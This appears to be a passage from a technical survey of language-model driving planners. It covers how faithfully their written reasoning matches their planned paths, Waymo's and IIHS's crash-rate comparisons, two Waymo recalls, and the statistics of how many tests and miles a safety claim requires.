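Checking whether a planner's words match its actions can give the wrong answer about which one controls the other. Nguyen and colleagues compared stated and actual changes of speed in CARLA for ORION, a driving VLA trained in that simulator. The two agreed on 74 to 100 per cent of the road, depending on the scenario and the distance to the hazard. When Alpamayo 1.5 approached a stopped car in its lane, agreement at medium range was 13 per cent, because Alpamayo had already slowed to a crawl while its text still contained the instruction to slow down.

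ORION therefore looked like the more faithful model, but when the researchers changed its text, they found that its path responds to patterns in the text unrelated to meaning. They took one of ORION's own texts that made it brake and inserted it at every step, which shortened the plan by 0.44 metres after three seconds. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION's words and driving agree because both respond to the same images. Manalu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on real footage, where replacing ORION's decision with a different one moved its path no more than paraphrasing the original did.

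### What training can change, and what it can cost

Training can make a model's path follow its text more closely. In CARLA, the newer Alpamayo 1.5 responded three to five times as strongly to inserted text as Alpamayo-R1 did. On real footage, negating the stated decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.60 metres and Alpamayo-R1's by 0.10 metres. NVIDIA's reward for agreement between text and path probably caused the difference, although Alpamayo 1.5 is also built on a different language model.

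A closer link between the text and the planned path is not necessarily safer. If the text controls the path, the car can stop for a speed bump the model imagined, and a sentence that overlooks a pedestrian can contribute to a collision. Such errors do no harm when the text has no control, but the explanation is then useless to an engineer who wants to know why the car did something. Nguyen and colleagues suggest detecting invented content before it reaches the part that plans the path, or limiting how far text can affect safety-critical decisions.

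Adapting a model to driving may also weaken its general understanding. The main part of *CausalDriveBench* has 7,285 questions about cause and effect in street scenes, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. Guessing would score 45.8 per cent. The general model Cosmos-Reason-2 scores 70.6 per cent, and Alpamayo 1.5, which Chembu and colleagues take to be its descendant, scores 36.9. OpenREAD lost only 2.3 points compared with its own parent model.

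The researchers suspect the reward for agreement, because it favours explanations that suit typical driving. OpenREAD's training instead rewarded correct answers and good paths separately. This is a guess based on three models that differ in many other ways. Alpamayo 1.5's score also understates its understanding, because its results suggest that it tends to answer no, and answers that the scoring software could not interpret counted as wrong.

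### Reasoning copied from a rule-based planner

Most reasoning labels are explanations that a person or a language model wrote after seeing what the driver did. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, replace them with a record of how a decision actually came about. Their teachers are rule-based planners, whose every step is open to inspection:

1. Run three planners in simulation: IDM, IDM with a rule for changing lanes, and PDM-Closed.
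2. For each type of scenario, choose the planner that drives it best.
3. Record what that planner computed, including the limits that applied, the candidate paths, the safety checks and the final choice.
4. Turn the record into a short text with four parts: the scene, the constraint, the candidates and the decision.
5. Fine-tune a small vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write this text from camera images and then output the planner's path.

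For a car 20 metres behind a slower one, the text might state that the desired gap is 19.9 metres and that the car should therefore brake gently. In the training data, at least, the stated reason determined the path.

With three cameras, the model's path over three seconds was on average 0.47 metres from its teacher's without reasoning, 0.28 metres with short reasoning texts and 0.26 metres with detailed ones. The share of paths with a large error fell from 8.3 to 6.4 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the short texts, so the length of the explanation mattered little.

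These open-loop results measure how well the model copies a rule-based planner. The method guarantees a link between reason and path only in the training examples. A network trained on them could still learn to produce the text and the path separately, as DriveMind's planner did. One test would be to edit the trained model's text, for example by changing the gap or the rejected candidates, and see whether the path changes accordingly.

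For rare situations, the choice of teacher is a serious limitation. At an accident site, PDM-Closed's record would show clearly why no candidate path was free, and a model that learned this reasoning accurately would also learn to wait. The method makes explanations more faithful by giving up the general knowledge that motivated using a language model, unless the model can apply the same steps to options its teachers never considered.

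### From wrong answers to wrong driving

A planner that answers questions badly may still drive well. Alpamayo 1.5 scored below chance on the causal questions, yet it planned the fourth most accurate paths of the 13 models Chembu and colleagues tested, with an average error of 1.31 metres. UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions. A network can use a pedestrian's position to plan a path even if its answers don't mention the pedestrian.

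Across the 13 models, the correlation between path error and question score was about −0.1. Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are decoupled, but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere between roughly −0.6 and +0.5. Path error was also measured in an open-loop test, which predicts closed-loop driving poorly. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models that understand a scene better also drive better in it.

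A planner's wrong answers cast some doubt on its driving skill, but they cast more doubt on the idea that this skill comes from knowledge it can put into words. If a model can't say whether a parked van affects its driving, it is unlikely to be using such knowledge when it handles the van correctly. It may have learned what to do from similar examples, and it may then fail when a situation has no close match in the training data.

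How much a wrong answer matters also depends on the design. In a driving VLA like Alpamayo 1.5, whose path hardly changes when the text is removed, a poor answer may not affect the driving. In a hybrid planner like the one Hallgarten and colleagues built, the answer determines the driving decision, and only the rule-based safety checks can stop the car from acting on a wrong one. Failure on questions about the current scene is therefore a direct warning about how such a planner will drive.

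## Evidence from public roads

Tests on public roads have real traffic, real weather and a real delay between an image and a steering command, so they avoid many of the doubts about tests in CARLA or AlpaSim. But people help the car much more in some road tests than in others, and how to interpret a good result depends on how much they helped.

A demonstration on a few routes shows that a planner can run in a car and complete those routes. If a driver supervises, the results reflect both the planner and the driver. Results from cars with nobody at the wheel come much closer to measuring the system alone, although staff may still be helping it remotely.

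### Demonstrations by Li Auto and NVIDIA

DriveVLM, which researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto presented in 2024, was one of the first language-model planners on a real car. In its "dual" version, a slow vision-language model interpreted the scene and proposed a rough path, and a faster conventional planner refined it. The researchers installed this version in a production car and reported that it worked in real driving, but their summary doesn't give the distance driven, the number of interventions or a comparison with the conventional planner alone.

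NVIDIA's road tests used a newer model. *Alpamayo-R1* reports "successful urban deployment" and confirms that the model's delay in the car was 99 milliseconds. A car travelling at 10 m/s moves about one metre in that time. A driving VLA can therefore be fast enough for road use, even though planners such as PlanAgent respond slowly.

Without a failure rate, though, we can learn little about safety from the tests. A planner that fails once in 1,000 kilometres would still complete a 20-kilometre route without failing 98 per cent of the time. One that fails fifty times less often would almost always complete it, so one successful drive hardly helps us tell them apart. Such a short drive is also unlikely to include many of the rare situations the model is meant for.

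### Supervised driving and XPeng's permit in Guangzhou

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains the two most relevant here. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a driver has to stay alert and be ready to take over at any time. At Level 4, the car does all the driving without supervision, within set limits on place and weather.

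A Level 2 system's crash record is weak evidence of how its planner would perform without a supervising driver. If a planner would crash once every 100,000 kilometres on its own and drivers prevent 99% of those crashes, the cars will crash only once every 10 million kilometres. Counting interventions doesn't fully solve the problem, because nervous drivers take over in situations the planner would have handled, and inattentive drivers sometimes fail to take over when it needs help. IIHS also warns that supervision is monotonous and that many drivers trust these systems too much.

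The Chinese carmaker XPeng says its second-generation VLA now covers Level 2 to Level 4. On 27 August 2026, the company announced that its robotaxis had obtained a remote-testing permit in Guangzhou, according to *第二代VLA实现L2至L4能力贯通 小鹏汽车进入主驾无人关键道路验证* (2026), an article on the Chinese car site Sina Auto (新浪汽车). The permit allows tests with no safety operator in the driver's seat on certain classes of the city's test roads. The article does not specify whether an employee may sit elsewhere in the car, and the permit's name suggests that staff supervise remotely.

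This is the most advanced road use of a driving VLA described here, but the permit only allows it to begin. The announcement contains no data on distance driven, interventions or crashes, and no comparison with human drivers or another planner. It therefore can't show how well XPeng's cars handle rare situations, or even ordinary traffic.

In the United States, companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but not how far the vehicles drove. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate how often their cars crash per mile.

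### Waymo's own crash figures

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. But a car can send a remote employee a request for information in a challenging or uncommon situation.

Waymo counts the crashes it must report to NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. For comparison, it uses police-reported crashes and estimated miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

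| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo's crashes / expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 / 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 / 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 / 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The crash counts here, and the intervals based on them, are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals treat the human rate as exact, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes. Even so, such large reductions are very unlikely to be due to chance. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles to compare them.

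The intervals understate the uncertainty in the human rate. Many drivers never report minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by assuming that police records miss 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The correction is reasonable, but it comes from a national estimate and may not fit these cities.

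Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash much better than others. At the average human rate, they would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. They had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes instead of an expected 72, and 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93. The difference was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 instead of 169. A careful planner can avoid hitting the car ahead but has less control over being hit from behind.

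An earlier peer-reviewed study from the company, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), found the same large effect at intersections over 56.7 million miles. The injury crash rate there was 96 per cent lower than the human benchmark (95 per cent confidence interval: 87 to 99 per cent).

### A separate count by IIHS

Waymo has an interest in these results, so it helps that IIHS, which US insurers fund, did its own analysis, although the mileage still came from Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas, again without freeways.

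The researchers had to make two very different sets of crash records comparable. Automated-vehicle companies had to report even slight contact, while people usually report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or expensive damage. Teoh and colleagues handled this as follows:

1. Remove duplicates, which reduced 1,692 reports from all companies to 977 incidents.
2. Exclude incidents on private property, incidents with the automation switched off, and events that were not really crashes, such as contact with a parking gate. After the removal of two more with incomplete descriptions, 736 remained.
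3. Read each description and judge whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree.
4. Keep the 159 crashes with the answer "yes" or "maybe". Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver.

These are the ratios of Waymo's rate to the human rate, where 1 would mean no difference:

| Kind of crash | Waymo's crashes | Ratio (95% interval) |
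|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Overall, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. The cyclist figure is based on only three crashes, so the true rate could be well below or well above the human one. The overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on very few miles.

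The third step is subjective, but its judgements match, if imperfectly, what the crash reports say about police involvement. The reports mention police involvement in 16 per cent of the crashes judged not reportable, 42 per cent of the "maybe" cases and 68 per cent of those judged reportable.

The choice of human benchmark can change the results considerably. For Los Angeles and Phoenix, IIHS's and Waymo's human injury rates match closely once both are corrected for unreported crashes. For San Francisco, IIHS's rate is 1.27 per million miles, or 1.87 with the correction, while Waymo uses 6.71. This is presumably mostly because Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive, whereas IIHS covers the whole urban area. Waymo's choice is fairer in principle, but with IIHS's corrected rate, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be about 64 per cent instead of 90.

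### Empty cars and average drivers

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes rather than their frequency, so it needs no mileage data and could include companies other than Waymo. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes compared and in 66 per cent of the human-driven ones. However, 52 per cent of the driverless vehicles in reported crashes were empty, so they had no passengers to injure. When driverless cars had people inside, someone was hurt in 44 per cent of crashes, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap.

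The 42 per cent figure can't be subtracted from Waymo's safety advantage, because Jang measured how often a crash injures somebody, while Waymo measures injury crashes per mile. Waymo points out that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes. Empty cars may make the injury figures look somewhat better, but they can't be the main reason for the low crash rate.

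The roads may also differ in ways the studies could not adjust for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage by speed limit, nobody can tell how much easier the slower roads made Waymo's driving. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. A crash rate below that average benefits the public, but Teoh and colleagues stress that it does not by itself make a system "safe".

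### What the record says about Waymo's language models

Waymo's driving record would be the best road evidence for language models in driving if it could be credited to them. Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) that vision-language models improve its system's reasoning about scenes. Its example is a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision site, where the car has to interpret the gestures in context.

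According to the same post, Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar and radar and use detailed maps. A separate onboard safety layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it. Waymo considers this layer essential because end-to-end networks are opaque. This system is quite different from a driving VLA that plans from camera images alone, so Waymo's crash figures don't apply to such a VLA.

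The figures also do not show what the language models contribute within Waymo's own system. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions to get enough data, so its totals do not show crash rates before and after a change of model. Even a direct comparison could easily miss the effect. Suppose that scenes which need this kind of understanding come up once every 100,000 miles, and that a language model halves the share of them that end in an injury crash, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would have about 182 injury crashes with the model and 209 without it, but two fleets with identical software could differ by that much through chance.

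Remote assistance makes it even harder to tell how much the language models contribute. Waymo's cars request it in uncommon situations, where general knowledge should matter most. If a car gets past an accident site after an employee has explained the scene, the drive counts as crash-free even though a person did part of the interpretation. A useful test would compare the system with and without its language models in a set of rare scenes and record how often the car needed help.

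### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to Waymo's filing with the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, according to *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) in the Atlanta newspaper AJC.

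Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles by changing how they operate, without bringing them to a workshop. As an interim measure, on the day of the incident it changed its maps and introduced weather-related limits to keep the cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. On 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that it still had to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

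The interim measure failed within about a month. More than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during one afternoon rush hour in May, and a Waymo car reached a flooded road before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert. Waymo relies on those alerts to plan for floods (Claims Journal, *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods*, 2026). Limiting where cars may drive works only if somebody can predict the danger, and the car has to handle unpredicted dangers itself. Waymo said at the time that it was still developing further software updates for flooded roads.

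Waymo also stopped its service in five cities, according to the headline of Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Stopping was a sensible precaution, but crash rates do not measure the disruption it caused. They also leave out delays like that of an AJC videographer whose Waymo got stuck three times in the Atlanta storm, turning a 20-minute commute into two and a half hours.

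### The construction-zone recall

The second recall concerned freeways, where Waymo had much less driverless experience. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in the version that Waymo filed on 2 July, lists these events:

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | one car drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone |
| 19 April | Phoenix | five more cars did the same |
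| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes with active construction |

After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. A month later, its cars in the Bay Area made a similar mistake, so Waymo restricted freeway driving again. In June, it decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver. The two recalls must largely cover the same cars, so adding their totals would count many cars twice.

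The filing gives two causes. Sometimes the car did not recognise the construction zone. In other cases, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so a car might have entered the closed lane to avoid one. The new software is better at recognising construction zones, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed how it tracks planned closures and made more remote help available. All its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June, thirteen days after the first update.

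### Why the recalls favour neither kind of planner

After years of driverless service, Waymo's cars still failed in some situations involving roadworks or heavy rain. These conditions are ordinary, but each particular combination of signs, cones, water and speed is less common. Waymo's low crash rate also did not establish how safe its cars were on freeways, because its published comparison covers only surface streets.

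Unlike human drivers, cars running the same software tend to repeat the same mistake, which is probably why five cars entered construction zones on one day and seven on another. The filing mentions no collision in any of the thirteen events, so the problem could have gone undetected if only crashes were counted. An advantage of identical software is that one update corrects every car.

In San Antonio, the car detected the water but then made the wrong decision, which a simple hand-written rule to stop at water of unknown depth could have prevented. Some of the Bay Area cars may have failed in a similar way, by giving a known construction zone too little weight. A supporter of language-model planners could fairly point out that any adult knows not to drive into a flood or past a "ramp closed" sign, and that a language model has read about both. But in the experiments on Alpamayo 1.5, the written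 reasoning and the planned path often disagreed, so knowing about a hazard may not be enough for a language-model planner either.

The filings also don't identify which part of the software made each decision. Waymo uses vision-language models, learned networks and a separate safety layer, and any of these, or the way they work together, could have caused the failures. No other planner faced the same roads. XPeng's announcement mentions no flooded or closed roads, but it gives no distance or list of incidents, so the omission is not evidence of better driving.

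Engineers could answer part of the question by simulating the approaches to these thirteen construction zones and the flooded road, then testing several planners on them with and without a language model. As with interPlan, a fair test would need variations that none of the designers had seen, because the filings have made the originals public.

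## How many tests and miles a safety claim needs

A planner that drove safely through simulations of Waymo's flooded road and thirteen construction-zone events might still fail often in similar situations. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate consistent with a given number of successes.

### The bound for a clean record

Suppose a planner fails with probability p each time it meets a certain type of situation, and the runs are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on p at 95 per cent confidence:

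(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. A planner with a failure rate above the bound would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of failing at least once.

Even perfect results on the benchmarks in this field leave fairly high failure rates possible:

| Clean runs | Equivalent to a perfect result on | Failure rate still possible |
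|---|---|---|
| 10 | one scenario type in interPlan | 26% |
| 80 | all of interPlan | 3.7% |
| 220 | Bench2Drive | 1.4% |
| 1,118 | Val14 | 0.27% |
| 3,000 | – | 0.10% |

A planner that passed all ten of interPlan's accident sites could therefore fail at as many as one in four such sites. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs at such sites without a failure. With one failure it takes about 4,700 runs, and with two it takes about 6,300.

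A planner needs a failure rate well below the bound being tested to have a good chance of finishing the test without a failure. A planner that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, compared with 74 per cent for one that fails once in 10,000.

The runs also have to be independent. Ten runs of one scenario in a simulator that repeats itself exactly count as one run, and ten accident sites on similar streets count as fewer than ten independent runs.

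### Miles without a death

The same formula works for miles. The recent human rate in the United States is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would need to drive 3 / (1.2 × 10⁻⁸), or 250 million, miles without a death.

The required mileage grows as human driving becomes safer. NHTSA reports 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2024, and its *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) estimates 1.10 for 2025. *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the agency's latest estimate, 1.02 for the first half of 2026. At that rate, the fleet needs about 294 million miles without a death. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would be slightly too few even if none of its crashes had been fatal.

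This argument comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. With the human rate of 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. They also worked out what it would take to answer harder questions:

| What the miles have to establish | For deaths | For reported injuries | For reported crashes |
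|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it is about the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row's mileage is higher because estimating the death rate requires observing deaths. With x deaths, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a margin of 20 per cent takes 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The third row gives the miles needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

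Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars. A large fleet can drive enough miles to show a reduction in injuries, especially if the reduction is large, so Waymo can demonstrate fewer injury crashes but not yet fewer deaths. Even a fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would average 0.6 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would miss the zero-death target 45 per cent of the time.

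These figures also depend on the human rate being known and being the right comparison. The national average includes motorcycle travel, with about 23 deaths per 100 million miles, and driving on freeways and country roads, so it is a poor match for robotaxis that drive only in cities.

### Error margins on benchmark scores

Benchmarks are much smaller than road fleets, and papers on planners often report differences of a point or two. RAD-LAD's 74 on interPlan against RAD's 72 is a good example. If we treat the scores as shares of 80 independent runs passed, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the variation due to chance, is

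√(0.72 × 0.28 / 80 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 80) = 0.070

or 7 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from a 12-point lead for RAD to a 16-point lead for RAD-LAD. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, each planner would have to drive about 7,700 scenarios.

This is too pessimistic for two reasons. interPlan gives partial marks, which vary less than pass-or-fail results. More importantly, both planners drove the same scenarios, and RAD-LAD includes RAD's candidate paths, so they probably succeed and fail mostly in the same places, and only the scenarios where their results differ help show which is better.

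Suppose the two planners get different results on six scenarios, with RAD-LAD passing four that RAD fails and RAD passing the other two. RAD-LAD then leads by 2.5 points, and the standard error falls to 3 points. But six coin tosses would split four to two, or more unevenly, 69 per cent of the time. If scenarios are scored only as pass or fail, the smallest lead that would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level is 7.5 points, from six wins and no losses. With partial marks, a small gain in nearly every scenario could also be convincing. Checking for that pattern requires each scenario's score, because the averages of 72 and 74 don't show how the gain was spread.

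SimLingo's result on Fail2Drive is much clearer. Its success rate fell by 24.3 points, from 79.3 to 55.0 per cent, over 100 pairs of routes when one feature of each route changed. Treating all the runs as independent gives a standard error of 6.4 points and a 95 per cent interval of about 12 to 37 points, so the drop is real but its size is uncertain.

Pairing should narrow this interval too. If SimLingo never succeeded on a shifted route after failing on its base route, the standard error would be 4.3 points and the interval 16 to 33 points. Each pair in which it failed on the base route but succeeded on the shifted one would widen the interval. If that happened for every base route it failed, the interval would be 9 to 40 points, but this is unlikely because the two routes in a pair share a location and traffic.

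Gerstenecker and colleagues also ran every route with three random seeds, which vary the simulator's random choices. Results on the same route may be related, because an awkward bend is there in all three runs. Counting the runs as 300 separate pairs would ignore this and shrink the unpaired interval to between 17 and 32 points. If ρ is the correlation between results on the same route, three runs give as much information as 3 / (1 + 2ρ) separate routes. That is three routes if the results are unrelated, 1.5 if ρ is 0.5, and one if the planner always does the same thing on a given route. Extra seeds improve the estimate of performance on these 100 pairs, but they can't replace new routes.

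The 100 pairs also belong to only 17 scenario classes. For claims about new kinds of rare situations, the effective sample size is therefore closer to 17 than to 100, and the uncertainty is larger.

Comparing two planners' drops in success rate gives even weaker evidence. TransFuser++, which has no language model, had a drop of 17.4 points, 6.9 fewer than SimLingo's. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that 6.9-point difference is about 9 points. Fail2Drive therefore shows clearly that SimLingo does worse after the changes, but its averages alone do not establish that SimLingo's success rate falls more than TransFuser++'s.

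### Benchmark averages and road risk

With enough scenarios, a benchmark score becomes precise, but it still isn't a crash rate. The risk per mile is a sum over types of situation:

risk = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

Here f is the number of times per mile that the car meets a type of situation, and p is the probability that the planner fails in it. A benchmark with the same number of scenarios for each type gives every type equal weight, regardless of its f.

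In this invented example, planner A has the better benchmark score but is the more dangerous of the two:

| Situation | Encounters per million miles | A fails in | B fails in | A's failures per million miles | B's failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | 2,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Crashed cars block the lane | 2 | 5% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| The road is flooded | 0.2 | 10% | 60% | 0.02 | 0.12 |
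| Benchmark score, or total risk | – | 95 | 70 | 2.12 | 0.92 |

A scores 25 points higher because it handles crashed cars and floods much better. But on the road it fails more than twice as often, because it is slightly worse at hard braking, which is needed much more often. The benchmark would probably not reveal this weakness, since A has a 90 per cent chance of a perfect result in 100 tests of hard braking.

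A fuller risk estimate also multiplies each term by the expected harm, because failures with the same score can differ in severity. At interPlan's accident sites, PDM-Closed scores zero because it stops and waits, which is inconvenient but rarely fatal. A planner that swerves into oncoming traffic can also score zero.

The share of crashes that involve rare situations also limits how much safety a language model could add by handling those situations better. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90 per cent of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that share holds, a planner that handled every unusual situation perfectly would prevent at most a tenth of the crashes. If it also crashed 11 per cent more often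 in ordinary conditions, the whole gain would disappear.

This does not make unusual situations safe. If they made up a thousandth of the miles and a tenth of the crashes, they would have about 110 times as many crashes per mile as ordinary driving. The study's figure is also a share of all crashes, so unusual situations could account for a larger share of deaths.

### Situations that nobody listed

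The sum has to include unlisted kinds of situation. In the earlier example of ten thousand equally rare kinds of situation, a benchmark of 50 kinds covers 0.5 per cent. A planner that handled all 50 perfectly would still meet an unlisted kind about every thousand kilometres. If it failed in 1 per cent of those, it would fail about every 100,000 kilometres, and its benchmark score would not measure those failures.

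Adding the unlisted kinds of situation to the benchmark one by one helps slowly, because each removes only a tiny part of the total. Gerstenecker and colleagues concede that, by definition, testing can never fully resolve the long tail. Holding some kinds back from developers, as Fail2Drive's rules do, gives a rough estimate of p for unfamiliar situations, but not of f, because researchers choose which situations to build.

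Records of real driving can help estimate f. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If a fleet records 1,000 unusual encounters and 150 of them are the only one of their kind, about 15 per cent of future unusual encounters will be of a kind not yet on the list. Unlike benchmarks, road miles include listed and unlisted situations in their natural proportions, at least for the places and weather in which the cars drive.

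### Making rare events frequent

Most road miles contain nothing dangerous, so they provide almost no information about crashes. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes how this rarity combines with the huge number of variables in a traffic scene, such as weather, road layout and road users' behaviour. The rarity problem gets worse as planners improve, because a safer planner produces fewer failures to learn from or count.

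Liu and Feng see language models as one possible way to overcome the shortage of training examples, since people learn to drive in under a hundred hours. General knowledge might let a planner handle a situation it has never seen, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to establish that the planner can do so.

Importance sampling does reduce that number. The simulator makes dangerous events more common than in real traffic, then gives each resulting crash less weight. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 100,000 drives, and the planner crashes in a tenth of these cases. Its crash rate is one in a million drives, so natural traffic would take about 50 million drives to produce 50 crashes. If the simulator instead stages the cut-in in half of all drives, a thousand drives will contain about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Cut-ins are now 50,000 times as common as in real traffic,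 so each crash counts as 1/50,000 of a crash. Dividing the weighted total by 1,000 drives gives the real-traffic crash rate of one in a million.

In general, if P(x) is the natural probability of a drive x and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic, then

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × sum over all crashes of P(x)/q(x)

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied this to whole streams of traffic. Their method works as follows:

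1. Build a traffic model from recordings of human driving, so that every manoeuvre has a natural probability.
2. During a simulated drive, look for critical moments, when a nearby car's manoeuvre could soon lead to a crash.
3. At those moments, let a neural network make dangerous manoeuvres by selected cars more likely. Leave the rest of the traffic as it is.
4. For each altered manoeuvre, divide its natural probability by its new one. Multiply these ratios together to get the weight of the drive.

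Rarity also makes it hard for the network to learn which manoeuvres are useful, so Feng and colleagues trained it only on critical moments. In one training task where ordinary reinforcement learning had failed, this discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps and allowed the network to learn.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car's crash rate per 400-metre drive was 3.21 × 10⁻³ in adversarial traffic and 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ in natural traffic. Estimating the natural crash rate to within 30 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence, required an average of 91,000 drives in adversarial traffic, instead of 190 million in natural traffic. At 30 m/s, this reduces the simulated driving time from about 80 years to two weeks, which matters a great deal for a language-model planner that barely runs in real time.

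Crashes became about 20,000 times as common, but the number of drives needed fell only about 2,100-fold. The rest of the benefit was lost because the crashes had unequal weights, so a few of them could dominate the average. This problem grows as scenes get longer and more complex. If 20 manoeuvres each have a ratio between ½ and 2, their product, which is the crash's weight, can be anywhere from about a millionth to about a million. Liu and Feng warn that this can make importance sampling very inefficient in complex scenarios.

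Feng and colleagues also tested a real Lincoln sedan on two test tracks, surrounding it with virtual traffic that its driving software treated as real. They reached the same precision after 156 drives on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. With natural traffic, each track would have required over 20 million drives.

### What an accelerated estimate assumes

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the crash rate in their simulated natural traffic. That rate may differ from the crash rate on real roads if the simulation doesn't match real traffic.

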